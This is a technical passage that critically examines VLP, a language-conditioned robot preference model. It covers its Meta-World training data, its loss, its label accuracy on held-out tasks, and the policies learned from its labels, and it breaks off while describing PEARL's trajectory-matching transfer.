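The training data come from Meta-World, which provides a scripted policy (a hand-written controller) for each of its 50 tasks. Liu and colleagues recorded 32 trajectories per task at each of three quality levels, or 4,800 in total. They reserved five tasks for testing, which leaves 4,320 trajectories for training.

Expert trajectories come from the scripted policy with a little random noise added to its actions. Medium trajectories come from the same policy with more noise, and stop when half the stages of the task are complete. For example, opening a drawer takes two stages, grasping the handle and pulling it, and a medium trajectory completes only the first. Random trajectories consist of actions drawn at random.

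The program treats the first stage as finished when the simulator indicates that the gripper is near the object. The gripper can be near a drawer handle without having grasped it, so some medium attempts may stop slightly early. The division into stages also suits some tasks better than others. For example, the project page includes a medium-level video for "reach", although that task consists only of moving the gripper to a position.

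The levels differ in ways unrelated to the task. Medium attempts are shakier than expert ones and end sooner. The random actions may be even easier to recognise. Liu and colleagues report sampling them between 0 and 1, but according to Yu and colleagues, Meta-World's actions range from −1 to 1. If the reported range is right, the arm only receives commands in the positive direction along each axis, so it drifts the same way in every random attempt. A model could then learn to rank attempts partly by shakiness and drift. A half-trained policy might show neither cue, or show both while making progress on the task.

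People wrote the scripted policies and stage signals for every VLP training task, so an earlier preprint's description of the dataset as built "without human annotations" is true only of the comparisons. The final paper more carefully describes the saving as replacing repeated annotation for each task with one round of data collection per domain. In a domain without scripted policies, someone would have to write them or find another source of graded attempts.

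Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to reword each task's instruction in 40 ways. The prompt contained the task's name, its original instruction, a picture of the scene, and examples of varied verbs and synonyms. One rewording for closing a drawer is "Shift closer and secure the drawer shut". Each rewording applies to every video of its task, whatever the quality of the attempt. The rewordings phrase the goal differently, but the prompt doesn't ask for new requirements, such as closing the drawer slowly.

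### Three kinds of comparison

Combining videos and instructions from different tasks gives three kinds of comparison. The examples use opening a drawer and closing a door. (Closing a door is actually one of the test tasks, so a different task would take its place in training.)

| Comparison | Videos | Instruction | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same task, its own instruction | Expert drawer opening; attempt that stops at the handle | "open the drawer" | Expert attempt wins |
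| Same task, another task's instruction | The same two drawer videos | "close the door" | Tie |
| Two tasks, instruction for one of them | Random movements in the drawer scene; expert door closing | "open the drawer" | Random drawer attempt wins |

Liu and colleagues call these intra-task, inter-language and inter-video preferences.

Because of the ties, the model has to count how competent the robot looks only when the task in the video matches the instruction, and the cross-attention layers make this possible. Adding a score for competence to a score for matching the instruction wouldn't work, because the gap between the two drawer videos would then be the same under every instruction. The model has to rank the more competent video higher under "open the drawer" but tie the two under "close the door".

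Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the ties train the model to ignore changes in language that don't affect the preference. But these comparisons replace the instruction with one for a different task rather than rewording it. If the model learns to treat "shut the drawer" like "close the drawer", that is probably because both wordings accompany the same videos and labels, and CLIP already encodes them similarly.

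*DecisionNCE* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a precedent for the cross-task comparisons. It used the Bradley-Terry model to train on videos of people with written descriptions, assuming that a video matches its own description better than a video of something else does. For example, someone opening a microwave is not following the instruction to close it. The assumption is reasonable when every video shows a nearly ideal performance of the described action. VLP extends it to videos in which the arm moves at random.

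For each instruction, the labels rank the videos in four tiers, from best to worst: expert attempts at the named task, medium attempts, random attempts and all videos of other tasks. The labels don't rank videos within the lowest tier, so under "unlock the door" they don't place a video of someone locking it below one of a basketball shot. They also don't rank one expert attempt above another, a limitation VLP shares with the three earlier systems.

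### The loss

For each training example, the program draws two videos v₁ and v₂ from one task, an instruction l for that task, and a video v′ and an instruction l′ from other tasks. Let H(a, b, l, y) be the cross-entropy loss for videos a and b under instruction l, where y is 0 if a should win, 1 if b should win and 0.5 for a tie. The loss is

L = H(v₁, v₂, l, y) + 0.1 H(v₁, v₂, l′, 0.5) + 0.5 H(v₁, v′, l, 0) + 0.5 H(v₂, v′, l, 0)

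Suppose v₁ shows an expert-level drawer opening, v₂ shows a medium-level one, and v′ shows a door closing. For the instruction "open the drawer", they score 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8. For "close the door", v₁ scores −0.5 and v₂ scores −0.9.

| Comparison | Score gap | Loss | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert against medium, "open the drawer" | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Expert against medium, "close the door" | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
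| Expert drawer opening against door closing | 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Medium drawer opening against door closing | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

The total is about 0.60. The two cross-task terms have a combined weight of 1, equal to that of the same-task term. The tie term has much less influence than its size suggests, because its loss is at least 0.69 even when the scores are equal. Closing its gap of 0.4 would reduce the total by only 0.002, whereas widening the same-task gap from 1 to 2 would reduce it by 0.19. Training therefore does little to reduce small gaps under another task's instruction, though it does discourage large ones.

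Every term compares two videos under a single instruction, so the loss leaves the constant c(l) for each instruction undetermined.

### Are the automatic labels right?

It isn't obvious that a video of random movements beside a drawer follows "open the drawer" any better or worse than a video of a door being closed expertly, since neither shows a drawer being opened. The label makes more sense as a judgment of which video belongs with the instruction. In Meta-World, the model can often predict that label by detecting whether a drawer is in view. Yu and colleagues warned about a similar problem for learning agents, which may memorise the training tasks if they can identify each task from the image alone.

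In a kitchen with both a drawer and a door, a preference model would need to do more than recognise the scene. Someone who had asked for an open drawer might well prefer a robot that fumbled at the drawer handle to one that closed the door neatly, but would have little reason to prefer random movements to the closed door. VLP's training data can't teach this distinction, because the competing attempts take place in separate scenes.

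The cross-task label is clearly wrong when two tasks overlap. Meta-World's training tasks include pressing a button from above and reaching past a wall to press a button from above. Under the instruction "press the button from the top", VLP's rule ranks an expert attempt in the scene with the wall below random movements in the scene without the wall, even though the expert attempt follows the instruction. Such errors are rare if the program samples tasks and quality levels evenly. The version with the wall is one of 44 other training tasks, and one in nine pairs would compare a random attempt with an expert one, so only about 1 in 400 cross-task comparisons for this instruction would have this error. Reaching, pushing and picking up a puck have similar pairs of tasks, but wrong labels of this kind are probably a smaller problem than the ease of recognising scenes.

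Ties have a similar problem when tasks overlap. In the scene with the wall, an expert attempt follows the instruction "press the button from the top" better than a random attempt does, but VLP labels the pair a tie. This trains the model to disregard success at a nearly identical task, even though judging a new task depends on such similarities.

One of two attempts at a task should sometimes be preferred under the opposite instruction too. An unlocking task begins with the door locked. An expert attempt unlocks it, while random movements usually leave it locked. The random attempt has the better outcome under "lock the door", but VLP again labels the pair a tie. LOReL's flipped negatives and ReWiND's rewound videos train a model to recognise movement away from the goal. VLP has no equivalent for a robot that skilfully does the opposite of the instruction.

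The weight of 0.1 limits the damage from false ties. When Liu and colleagues raised it to 0.5, the model became less accurate on same-task pairs. This is consistent with harm from false ties, but a strong pull towards equal scores could reduce accuracy even if every tie label were correct.

### Labelling a new task

To use VLP on a new task, a researcher needs an instruction and a set of recorded attempts. The recordings have to include useful behaviour, because the policy learns offline, without further practice in the simulator.

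A program first divides the recordings into two groups of similar trajectories using K-means clustering, as Liu, Du and colleagues (2023) did in *PEARL*. It then takes 100 segments of 50 steps from each group and pairs them across the groups. If the groups roughly separate good attempts from bad ones, most pairs should have a clear winner. VLP scores both segments under the instruction and labels the higher-scoring one the winner. The label records only which segment won, so a score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3.

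The quality levels in VLP's dataset describe whole attempts, but a 50-step segment may show only part of one. Early segments from an expert attempt and a medium attempt might both show the arm approaching the handle. The model then has little basis for choosing between them, and the recorded label doesn't show that the choice was close to a guess.

One hundred labels is a small set compared with the 500 to 4,000 scripted labels per task that Hejna and Sadigh (2023) used in the Meta-World experiments of *Inverse Preference Learning*. With so few labels, the choice of pairs and the learning algorithm can both affect the policy considerably. Liu and colleagues tried three algorithms.

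### Learning a policy from the labels

Preference IQL (P-IQL) first fits a reward r(s, a) for each step, so that the segment VLP preferred has the larger total reward. Hejna and Sadigh found that stopping this training too early or too late gave worse policies.

P-IQL then learns a policy from the rewards with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm. IQL estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s), the value of the state. It fits V with a squared error that weights underestimates more heavily than overestimates (0.7 to 0.3 in VLP's experiments). If two equally common actions in a state have Q-values of 0 and 1, V becomes 0.7 instead of the average of 0.5. V therefore reflects the better recorded actions, and IQL never has to estimate the value of actions absent from the data. IQL then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving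 more weight to those whose Q exceeds V.

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which Hejna and Sadigh developed, removes the separate reward network. Q already contains the reward, since the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Rearranging that relation gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. IPL puts this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts Q until the implied rewards agree with the labels.

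Adding the same constant to every step's reward shifts Q but leaves preferences between segments of equal length unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.1 to the reward at each step of an endless task raises Q by 10. Q could therefore keep growing without fitting the labels any better. IPL prevents this by penalising the squared implied rewards, which keeps those rewards near zero. When Hejna and Sadigh removed the penalty, the score on a simulated lifting task fell from 87.2 to 52.6.

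*Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL; Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) goes further and trains only a policy. CPL assumes that people judge a segment by its regret, which is how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and neither of two segments reaches it. Both segments have the same total reward, even if the robot moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other, but the segment where it moves away has higher regret.

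Under a standard assumption that the best policy keeps some randomness, the advantage of an action (how good it is compared with the state's value) is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives it. CPL can therefore replace the unknown advantages with the policy's own log-probabilities:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = σ( α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ¹|sₜ¹) − α Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ²|sₜ²) )

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the segments, the σ outside the brackets is the logistic function, and α is a positive constant. Training makes the actions in the preferred segment more probable relative to those in the other segment. An adjustment gives the other segment less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions. In image-based experiments by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, CPL needed 2.1 million parameters and P-IQL needed 9.6 million.

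P-IQL and IPL assume that the preferred segment has higher total reward, whereas CPL assumes that it has lower regret. VLP's preprint refers to an analysis in which the model's scores resemble negative regret under mild conditions, but the final paper omits it. The two assumptions can conflict. Suppose one segment starts with the drawer almost closed and shows the last push, while another starts with the arm far away and shows a perfect approach. Both have zero regret, so labels based on regret would rate them equal. VLP would probably score the last push higher, because its training labels rank attempts by how much of the task they complete. CPL would then learn to lower the probability of the actions in the perfect approach relative to those in the last push.

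## VLP on unseen tasks and unseen instructions: what its tests show

On tasks absent from its training data, VLP ranks about 97% of pairs in the same order as the simulator's reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model generalises to unseen tasks and unseen instructions. Their results are good evidence that its labels transfer to related tasks, but much weaker evidence that the model follows new instructions, because a model that ignored the instruction could have passed most of the tests.

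### Label accuracy on held-out tasks

Accuracy in this table means agreement with scripted labels.

| Test | Training tasks | Accuracy on each test task | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World, main test | 45 | Button Press 93%, Door Close 100%, Drawer Close 96%, Faucet Close 100%, Window Open 98% | 97.4% |
| Meta-World, ML45 split | 45 | Bin Picking 95%, Box Close 90%, Door Lock 100%, Door Unlock 100%, Hand Insert 100% | 97.0% |
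| ManiSkill2 | 8 | LiftCube 100%, OpenCabinetDoor 100%, PushChair 93.8% | 97.9% |

The main test has the same proportions as the standard ML45 split, but Liu and colleagues chose the five test tasks themselves. All five closely resemble training tasks. The training tasks listed on their project page include opening a door, a drawer and a faucet, and closing a window. For the Button Press test task, training includes pressing a button behind a wall and pressing one from above.

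Four of the five test tasks reverse a training task, so VLP was trained on the same objects and nearly the same frames. But a model that had only learned that windows should end up closed would get Window Open wrong, which means VLP hasn't just memorised a good final state for each object. It may have learned what "open" means, or it may recognise a purposeful attempt whichever way the window moves.

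The ML45 test removes some of this help. It holds out both locking and unlocking a door, so no training task involves a lock, and VLP still reaches 100% on both. VLP's lowest score is 90%, on Box Close, where the robot must put a lid on a box.

The training tasks for the ManiSkill2 test also come from ManiSkill2, so the test doesn't measure transfer between simulators. They include picking up and stacking cubes, which resemble LiftCube, and opening cabinet drawers, which resembles OpenCabinetDoor. No training task is as similar to PushChair, the hardest of the three test tasks. The 93.8% for PushChair can't come from 100 pairs, but 15 out of 16 or 30 out of 32 would round to it, so this test may be very small.

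The behaviour in the Meta-World tests probably resembles the training data too. Liu and colleagues compared VLP's labels in the main test with labels based on the quality level of each attempt, and found 99.0% agreement. The test attempts therefore seem to have the same three quality levels as the training data, so cues such as shakiness are likely to indicate quality in the tests as well.

Liu and colleagues compared VLP with several pretrained models on the same five tasks:

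- R3M learned from videos of people's everyday activities, and reached 85.0% accuracy.
- VIP scores how close an image is to a goal image, here the last frame of an expert video. It reached 66.8%.
- LIV extends VIP to goals in words, and reached 62.2%.
- CLIP, which also supplies VLP's encoders, reached 57.4%.
- VLM-RM turns CLIP's image-text match into a reward and can correct for a neutral description such as "door". It reached 59.8% without the correction and 38.0% with it.
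- RoboCLIP scores a whole video against a description or a demonstration, and reached 52.4%.

None of these models was trained on the 45 Meta-World tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of VLP's method from that of its data. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same videos with a different objective, or the same network without the instruction.

### How much of the accuracy needs the instruction

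Liu and colleagues ran an experiment close to that second comparison, varying the weights of two terms in VLP's loss. The tie term covers two videos of one task under another task's instruction, and the two-task term covers videos of two different tasks, where the preferred video should be the one from the task named in the instruction.

| Tie weight | Two-task weight | Same-task accuracy | Two-task accuracy | Tie loss |
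| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.5 (VLP's setting) | 97.4% | 91.7% | 0.705 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 0.699 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 96.2% | 63.0% | 0.775 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 95.4% | 74.1% | 0.728 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 85.8% | 74.7% | 0.702 |

Removing the two-task comparisons cuts two-task accuracy from 91.7% to 63.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Same-task accuracy falls only from 97.4% to 96.2%. Liu and colleagues say that without the two-task comparisons, VLP degenerates into an ordinary preference model that isn't conditioned on language. If so, a model that barely uses the instruction still orders 96% of same-task pairs correctly on unseen tasks. The headline figure of 97.4% is a same-task accuracy, so it can't be evidence that VLP uses the instruction.

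This is unsurprising, because both attempts are at the same task, and a person watching them without sound or captions could usually tell which robot was making progress.

The two-task accuracy of 91.7% is better evidence that VLP uses language, because the model has to match an instruction to the right video on tasks it hasn't trained on. But, as with the training labels, recognising the drawer is usually enough, and CLIP could already match nouns to pictures before any robot training. The attention maps that Liu and colleagues publish for two test tasks have the same limitation. Given an instruction about the drawer, the model attends to the drawer's edges, but the scene contains little else to attend to.

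The table gives one figure per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Two-task accuracy drops to about 74% both when the tie weight is lowered to 0 and when it is raised to 0.5, which may partly reflect this variation. VLP's chosen setting has the highest same-task accuracy on the test tasks. If Liu and colleagues used these results to choose it, 97.4% is a slight overestimate.

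### What the tie loss measures

If the model's scores for two videos differ by a gap g, the loss for a tie label is

½ log(1 + e^g) + ½ log(1 + e^−g) ≈ ln 2 + g²/8

The lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, which occurs when the gap g is 0. VLP's loss of 0.705 is only 0.012 higher. If every pair had the same gap, that loss would correspond to a gap of about 0.31, and the model would predict a 58% chance of one video winning instead of 50%. Without the two-task comparisons, the loss is 0.775, which under the same assumption corresponds to a gap of about 0.8 and a prediction of 69%.

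A model that gave every video the same score would reach the loss floor exactly, so a loss near the floor matters only because VLP also orders videos well under the correct instruction. A gap of 0.31 could still be important, because if the small gaps consistently favour the more competent attempt, VLP would order drawer-closing attempts correctly even under "press the button".

The existing recordings could be used to test whether the instruction affects how VLP ranks two attempts at the same task, by measuring its accuracy on these pairs under the wrong instruction. If accuracy stayed near 97%, the instruction would have no effect on the ranking. If it fell to about 50%, VLP would be favouring the more competent attempt only when the instruction matches the task. Liu and colleagues report the loss for these comparisons but not the accuracy.

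### Pairs that nearly always have the same winner

The test pairs are easier still because Liu and colleagues draw the two segments of each pair from different clusters of trajectories. If one cluster contains most of the good trajectories, the segment from that cluster will nearly always be the preferred one.

The published figures make it possible to check how one-sided the labels are. Besides accuracy, Liu and colleagues report the correlation between VLP's labels and the scripted labels. For labels with two values, the correlation depends on four counts. Let a be the number of pairs where both labels favour the first segment, d the number where both favour the second, and b and c the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement. Then

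correlation = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

On Drawer Close, accuracy is 96% but the correlation is only 0.438. If each segment won half the time, four disagreements in 100 pairs would give a correlation of about 0.92. A correlation of 0.438 requires very lopsided labels. With a = 95, b = 4, c = 0 and d = 1, the formula gives 95 / √(99 × 1 × 95 × 5) = 0.438. Assuming 100 pairs per task and no ties, the same calculation reproduces the correlations for the other two tasks where VLP and the simulator disagree.

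| Task | VLP's accuracy | Correlation | Wins for the more successful side, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button Press | 93% | 0.581 | 96 in one set of labels, 89 in the other |
| Drawer Close | 96% | 0.438 | 99 in one set, 95 in the other |
| Window Open | 98% | 0.571 | 99 in one set, 97 in the other |

The correlation is the same whichever set of labels is VLP's, so these figures don't show whether VLP's labels are the more one-sided set. Either way, one side wins at least 89% of the pairs. If the order within pairs were random, each side would win about half of them, so the sides almost certainly correspond to the clusters. Depending on which set is VLP's, always choosing the segment from the better cluster would be right on 89% or 96% of Button Press pairs, 95% or 99% of Drawer Close pairs, and 97% or 99% of Window Open pairs. VLP's accuracies of 93%, 96% and 98% are no better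 than this on the whole.

VLP still has to rank the clusters in the right order, and it does so on all five tasks, but this is closer to one decision per task than to 100. The other models' results fit this explanation. With 100 independent pairs, a score unrelated to the task should be right about 50% of the time, give or take 5 points. VLM-RM with its correction is right on 10% of Door Close pairs, and LIV is right on 16% of Window Open pairs. These scores separate the clusters well but rank them in the wrong order.

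The clusters could also make it easier to pick the more competent attempt. Suppose a model can recognise random movement but can't tell an expert attempt from a medium one. It would be right about 83% of the time on an even mixture of expert-medium, expert-random and medium-random pairs. If one cluster contained only random attempts and the other contained none, it would be right on every pair with one attempt from each cluster.

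Liu, Du and colleagues used the same two-cluster method in *PEARL*, where they transferred preferences from one task to another without language. Their labels were 68% to 87% accurate on Meta-World. The attempts came from an agent that was still learning, which probably made the pairs harder to label than VLP's, whose quality levels were clearly separated.

### New wordings and wrong colours

For unseen instructions, Liu and colleagues kept the five unseen tasks of the main test and changed the wording.

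| Instruction | Same-task accuracy | Two-task accuracy | Tie loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original style | 97.4% | 91.7% | 0.705 |
| Short phrase, such as "close door" | 95.8% | 90.5% | 0.704 |
| Longer description | 97.0% | 91.9% | 0.704 |
| Correct object colour | 97.0% | 91.9% | 0.705 |
| Incorrect object colour | 97.0% | 91.8% | 0.705 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that phrases do worse because they contain too little information about the task. But "close door" states the goal completely, and the difference is small. With 100 pairs for each of five tasks, 97.4% is 487 correct pairs and 95.8% is 479, so the whole drop is eight pairs. If the two figures came from separate samples, the standard error of their difference would be

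√(0.974 × 0.026/500 + 0.958 × 0.042/500) ≈ 0.0115

or 1.15 percentage points. The drop of 1.6 points is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

Both wordings were probably tested on the same pairs, in which case the drop in standard errors depends on how many labels changed. If the phrases made eight correct labels wrong and corrected none, the drop would be 2.8 standard errors. If no pair was mislabelled under both wordings, 34 labels would have changed and the drop would again be 1.4 standard errors. These calculations still treat the pairs as independent, although the clusters largely determine which member of a pair wins. The other wordings differ from the original by only two pairs.

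Rewording the instruction barely changes how VLP ranks attempts at a single task. But removing most of VLP's language training barely changes the ranking either, so this stability can't be evidence that VLP understands the new words. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model write the instructions instead of GPT-4V, accuracy was 97.6% and 97.0%, respectively. This result is also inconclusive, because the weaker models may write equally good instructions, or the quality of the instructions may hardly matter for these pairs.

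The two-task results are more informative because VLP has to use some language to do well on them. They range from 90.5% to 91.9%, so the model can still match scenes to instructions in several styles. However, even the short phrases name the object, so the model may be using only the noun.

In one condition of the colour test, the instruction mentions a "green button" although the button is red, and accuracy does not change. Liu and colleagues consider this a sign of strong generalisation, but a model that ignores colour words entirely would get the same result. The behaviour may well be what a user wants, since someone who asks for the green button when there is only a red one has probably made a mistake.

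Nothing in the scene shows which of these explanations is right. According to Yu and colleagues, the robot in each Meta-World task handles only one or two objects, and Button Press has a single button. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, likewise points out that when one object is the obvious target, a successful attempt doesn't show whether the policy responded to the instruction.

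Colour would matter in a scene with both a red button and a green button. Given one attempt that presses the red button and another that presses the green, "press the green button" and "press the red button" should produce opposite preferences. A model that ignored colour would give the same preference both times and be right half the time. A model that used colour only when it was needed would pass both this test and the original.

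### Policies trained on the labels

Liu and colleagues also trained policies on VLP's labels and on scripted labels, using 100 labels per task and the three algorithms from the previous section. Each cell in the table gives the success rate with scripted labels, then with VLP's labels.

| Task | Labels that differ | P-IQL | IPL | CPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button Press | 7 | 72.6% → 90.1% | 50.6% → 56.0% | 74.5% → 83.9% |
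| Drawer Close | 4 | 49.3% → 64.9% | 64.3% → 63.2% | 45.6% → 57.5% |
| Window Open | 2 | 62.4% → 69.7% | 54.1% → 61.4% | 91.6% → 99.1% |
| Door Close | 0 | 79.2% → 79.2% | 61.5% → 61.5% | 98.5% → 98.5% |
| Faucet Close | 0 | 51.1% → 51.1% | 45.4% → 45.4% | 80.0% → 80.0% |
| Average | | 62.9% → 71.0% | 55.2% → 57.5% | 78.0% → 83.8% |

The results are averages over five random seeds. For each run, Liu and colleagues evaluated the policy every 5,000 training steps, averaged eight neighbouring evaluations and kept the highest average. This makes every figure somewhat optimistic, because a user couldn't choose the best moment to stop training without measuring success.

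Success is identical on Door Close and Faucet Close because the labels are identical, so all of P-IQL's eight-point gain comes from the 13 labels out of 500 that differ. The gains on Button Press and Drawer Close are several times their standard errors over seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky seed. The gain on Window Open is less certain, at under two standard errors. However, the seeds apparently share one set of 100 pairs per task, so the spread between them doesn't measure how much success would change with different pairs.

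Liu and colleagues propose that the simulator's reward may misstate the goal on these three tasks, which would make VLP's labels better than the scripted labels they are measured against. The results on two of the tasks give this some support. On Button Press, VLP's labels differ from the scripted labels on seven pairs but from the quality levels on only one, so at least six of the seven disputed labels agree with the quality levels. On Window Open, both disputed labels agree with the quality levels.

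Agreement with the quality levels doesn't prove that the simulator's reward is wrong, though, because a 50-step segment may show only part of an attempt. Suppose one segment shows an expert attempt approaching the button, and another shows a medium attempt that has already reached it. The reward includes credit for reaching the object, so it may correctly score the medium segment higher for that short stretch. The quality levels rank the expert segment higher because the expert attempt goes on to succeed. A label that favours expert behaviour even in its early steps could be more useful for training a policy, even if the reward represents the goal correctly.

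Drawer Close fits the proposal less well. VLP differs from the scripted labels on four pairs there, and from the quality levels on four pairs. If these are the same four, VLP is wrong on them by both standards, yet P-IQL's success rises by almost 16 points. Changing a few labels in such a one-sided set may have large and unpredictable effects. Repeatedly flipping four labels at random would measure this.

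The proposal would be easy to check. Someone could watch the 13 disputed pairs and judge which segment in each is better. A researcher could also test whether the disputed labels depend on the choice of reward function, because the version of Meta-World by McLean and colleagues offers both the older and the newer ones.

### When better labels don't give better policies

More accurate labels produced better policies on Door Close but not on Faucet Close, as the next table shows. All the policies were trained with P-IQL.

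| Source of labels | Door Close: label accuracy | Door Close: success | Faucet Close: label accuracy | Faucet Close: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLP | 100% | 79.2% | 100% | 51.1% |
| VIP | 57% | 54.2% | 100% | 51.1% |
| R3M | 98% | 72.4% | 98% | 58.0% |
| LIV | 97% | 67.9% | 97% | 62.3% |
| VLM-RM with correction | 10% | 45.7% | 65% | 51.3% |
| RoboCLIP | 61% | 47.6% | 63% | 62.1% |
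| CLIP | 49% | 53.3% | 38% | 60.2% |
| VLM-RM without correction | 59% | 57.6% | 25% | 57.3% |

On Faucet Close, policies trained on VLP's labels, which are all correct, succeed 51.1% of the time, while those trained on LIV's labels, with three errors in 100, succeed 62.3% of the time. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors and may be chance, given how many comparisons the table contains. But training on CLIP's labels, which are wrong more often than right, gives 60.2%, so these results show no sign that accurate labels help. The choice of algorithm matters far more on this task, since CPL reaches 80.0% with VLP's labels.

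A policy can do reasonably well with bad labels because it also learns from the recorded behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained several offline algorithms on 15 Meta-World tasks with rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. IQL, which P-IQL uses, did gradually worse as the reward became less accurate, but on many tasks its policies were not much worse than ones trained only to imitate the data.

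They attribute this to offline algorithms avoiding actions absent from the recordings. If most ways of staying close to the recorded behaviour lead towards the goal, the policy can succeed with a wrong reward. The effect was weaker on datasets with more varied behaviour. VLP's quality levels include random movement, so the effect might be weaker there too, but the 45.7% success with 10% accurate labels on Door Close suggests it is still present.

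Li and colleagues recommend training with deliberately wrong rewards as a control. For VLP, this would mean running P-IQL with random and reversed labels on every task.

On Door Close, Button Press and Window Open, the models with the most accurate labels also give the best policies among the pretrained models and VLP. This does not hold on Drawer Close or Faucet Close. On Drawer Close, RoboCLIP's labels are 43% accurate, but policies trained on them succeed 73.0% of the time, compared with 64.9% for VLP's labels and 49.3% for the scripted ones.

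Liu and colleagues also used the pretrained models' scores directly as rewards for IQL. Average success ranged from 38.5% with R3M to 59.4% with VIP. Turning scores into comparison labels raised R3M's result to 60.4% but lowered VIP's to 51.9%. Results for LIV, CLIP and the two versions of VLM-RM changed by about five points or less in either direction. VLP's 71.0% is the highest average by either method, but using comparisons instead of raw scores doesn't reliably explain its advantage.

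### One scene, two opposite instructions

None of these experiments gives the model two competent attempts in the same scene and asks which one followed the instruction.

A direct test of whether the model uses the instruction could compare two recordings that start with a half-open drawer. In v₁ the robot closes the drawer, and in v₂ it opens it fully, equally smoothly and at the same speed. The test would score both recordings under l₁, "close the drawer", and l₂, "open the drawer", and count the pair as correct only if v₁ scores higher under l₁ and v₂ scores higher under l₂. A model that ignores language would rank the recordings the same way both times and always fail. Random guessing would pass a quarter of the time.

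The scores also give a measure of how much the instruction matters:

D = [f(v₁|l₁) − f(v₂|l₁)] − [f(v₁|l₂) − f(v₂|l₂)]

Suppose the model's score is a measure of competence plus a constant for the instruction, f(v|l) = g(v) + c(l). Each bracket then equals g(v₁) − g(v₂), so D is zero however well the model recognises competent behaviour. A positive D shows that the instruction shifts the preference in the right direction, but the shift may be too small to change which video the model prefers. If v₁ scores 1.3 higher than v₂ under "close the drawer" and 0.3 higher under "open the drawer", D is 1.0, but the model still prefers the wrong video for opening.

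The test needs new recordings from a shared starting point, because in Meta-World's own recordings of opening and closing a drawer, the drawer starts in a different position for each task and the first frame could reveal which task it is. Locking and unlocking a door would be especially useful, because the ML45 split holds out both tasks and VLP already has perfect same-task accuracy on each.

It's hard to predict how well VLP would distinguish a task from its opposite. Some of its two-task training comparisons pair opposites, such as pressing a handle down and pulling it up, but most pair tasks that involve different objects.

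Two later reward models, RoboReward-8B and Robometer, failed a similar test, in which the instruction named one of two drawers. *CriticHack* (2026) rescored existing recordings under changed instructions. Under "open the top drawer", RoboReward-8B gave an average of 4.83 out of 5 to attempts that opened the top drawer and 4.91 to attempts that opened the middle one. Robometer didn't distinguish the drawers correctly either, although its scores fell sharply under an unrelated instruction. A test that used only unrelated instructions would have missed this failure.

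## Carrying preferences to a new task by matching or by stated reasons

When VLP labels attempts at a new task, its only information about what the user wants is the instruction. PEARL uses no language and transfers labels from a task that already has them by matching trajectories between the two tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, which adds language by pairing each training comparison with a reason, such as "the cube is larger", that may also apply to other tasks.

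### Matching trajectories by their distances

Comparing a button-pressing trajectory directly with a window-opening one is of little use, because the right gripper position for one task is wrong for the other. Comparing the distances within each task is more useful. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents whose states look different but form a line for both agents. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures how well two such arrangements match.

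For source trajectories xᵢ and target trajectories yⱼ, Liu and colleagues look for the match T that minimises

Σ | d_s(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d_t(yⱼ, yⱼ′) |² Tᵢⱼ Tᵢ′ⱼ′

where the sum runs over all i, i′, j and j′. The distances d_s and d_t each apply within one task, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight linking xᵢ to yⱼ. Every trajectory has a fixed total weight, so the match has to use all of them.

Suppose the source task has a success A, a partial success B and a failure C. The distance from A to B is 1, from B to C is 3, and from A to C is 4. The target trajectories P, Q and R have the same distances in the same order. Matching A to P, B to Q and C to R gives a mismatch of 0, so the method chooses it over the reversed match, which links A to R, B to Q and C to P. The reversed match twice pairs a distance of 1 with a distance of 3, a squared difference of 4 each time. Each link has weight 1/3 and the sum counts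 each pair in both orders, so the total mismatch is 2 × (4 + 4)/9, or about 1.78.

The label for a target pair is then a weighted sum of source labels:

z(yⱼ, yⱼ′) = Σ Tᵢⱼ Tᵢ′ⱼ′ z(xᵢ, xᵢ′)

A label of 0 favours the first trajectory and 1 the second. For P and Q, only the source pair A and B has any weight, and its label is 0, so the sum is 0. Reversing the order to Q and P gives a sum of 1/9. PEARL rescales these sums to between 0 and 1 and rounds them, so P is preferred to Q in both orders. In practice, an approximate solver spreads each trajectory's weight over several partners, which makes the label a weighted vote.

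Some of the resulting labels are wrong. To reduce their effect, Liu and colleagues replace the single reward for each step with a normal distribution whose variance represents uncertainty. The loss combines the usual comparison loss on the mean rewards with a smaller one on sampled rewards. Large variances increase the second loss, so training would shrink them to zero. A further term prevents this by penalising distributions that become too narrow.

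### Labels and policies on ten task pairs

Each match uses four source trajectories (two expert and two random) and four target trajectories (two from each of the clusters that VLP later adopted). The first eight task pairs below come from Meta-World, and the last two from Robomimic, a benchmark with demonstrations by people of varying skill. Success rates are averages over five seeds.

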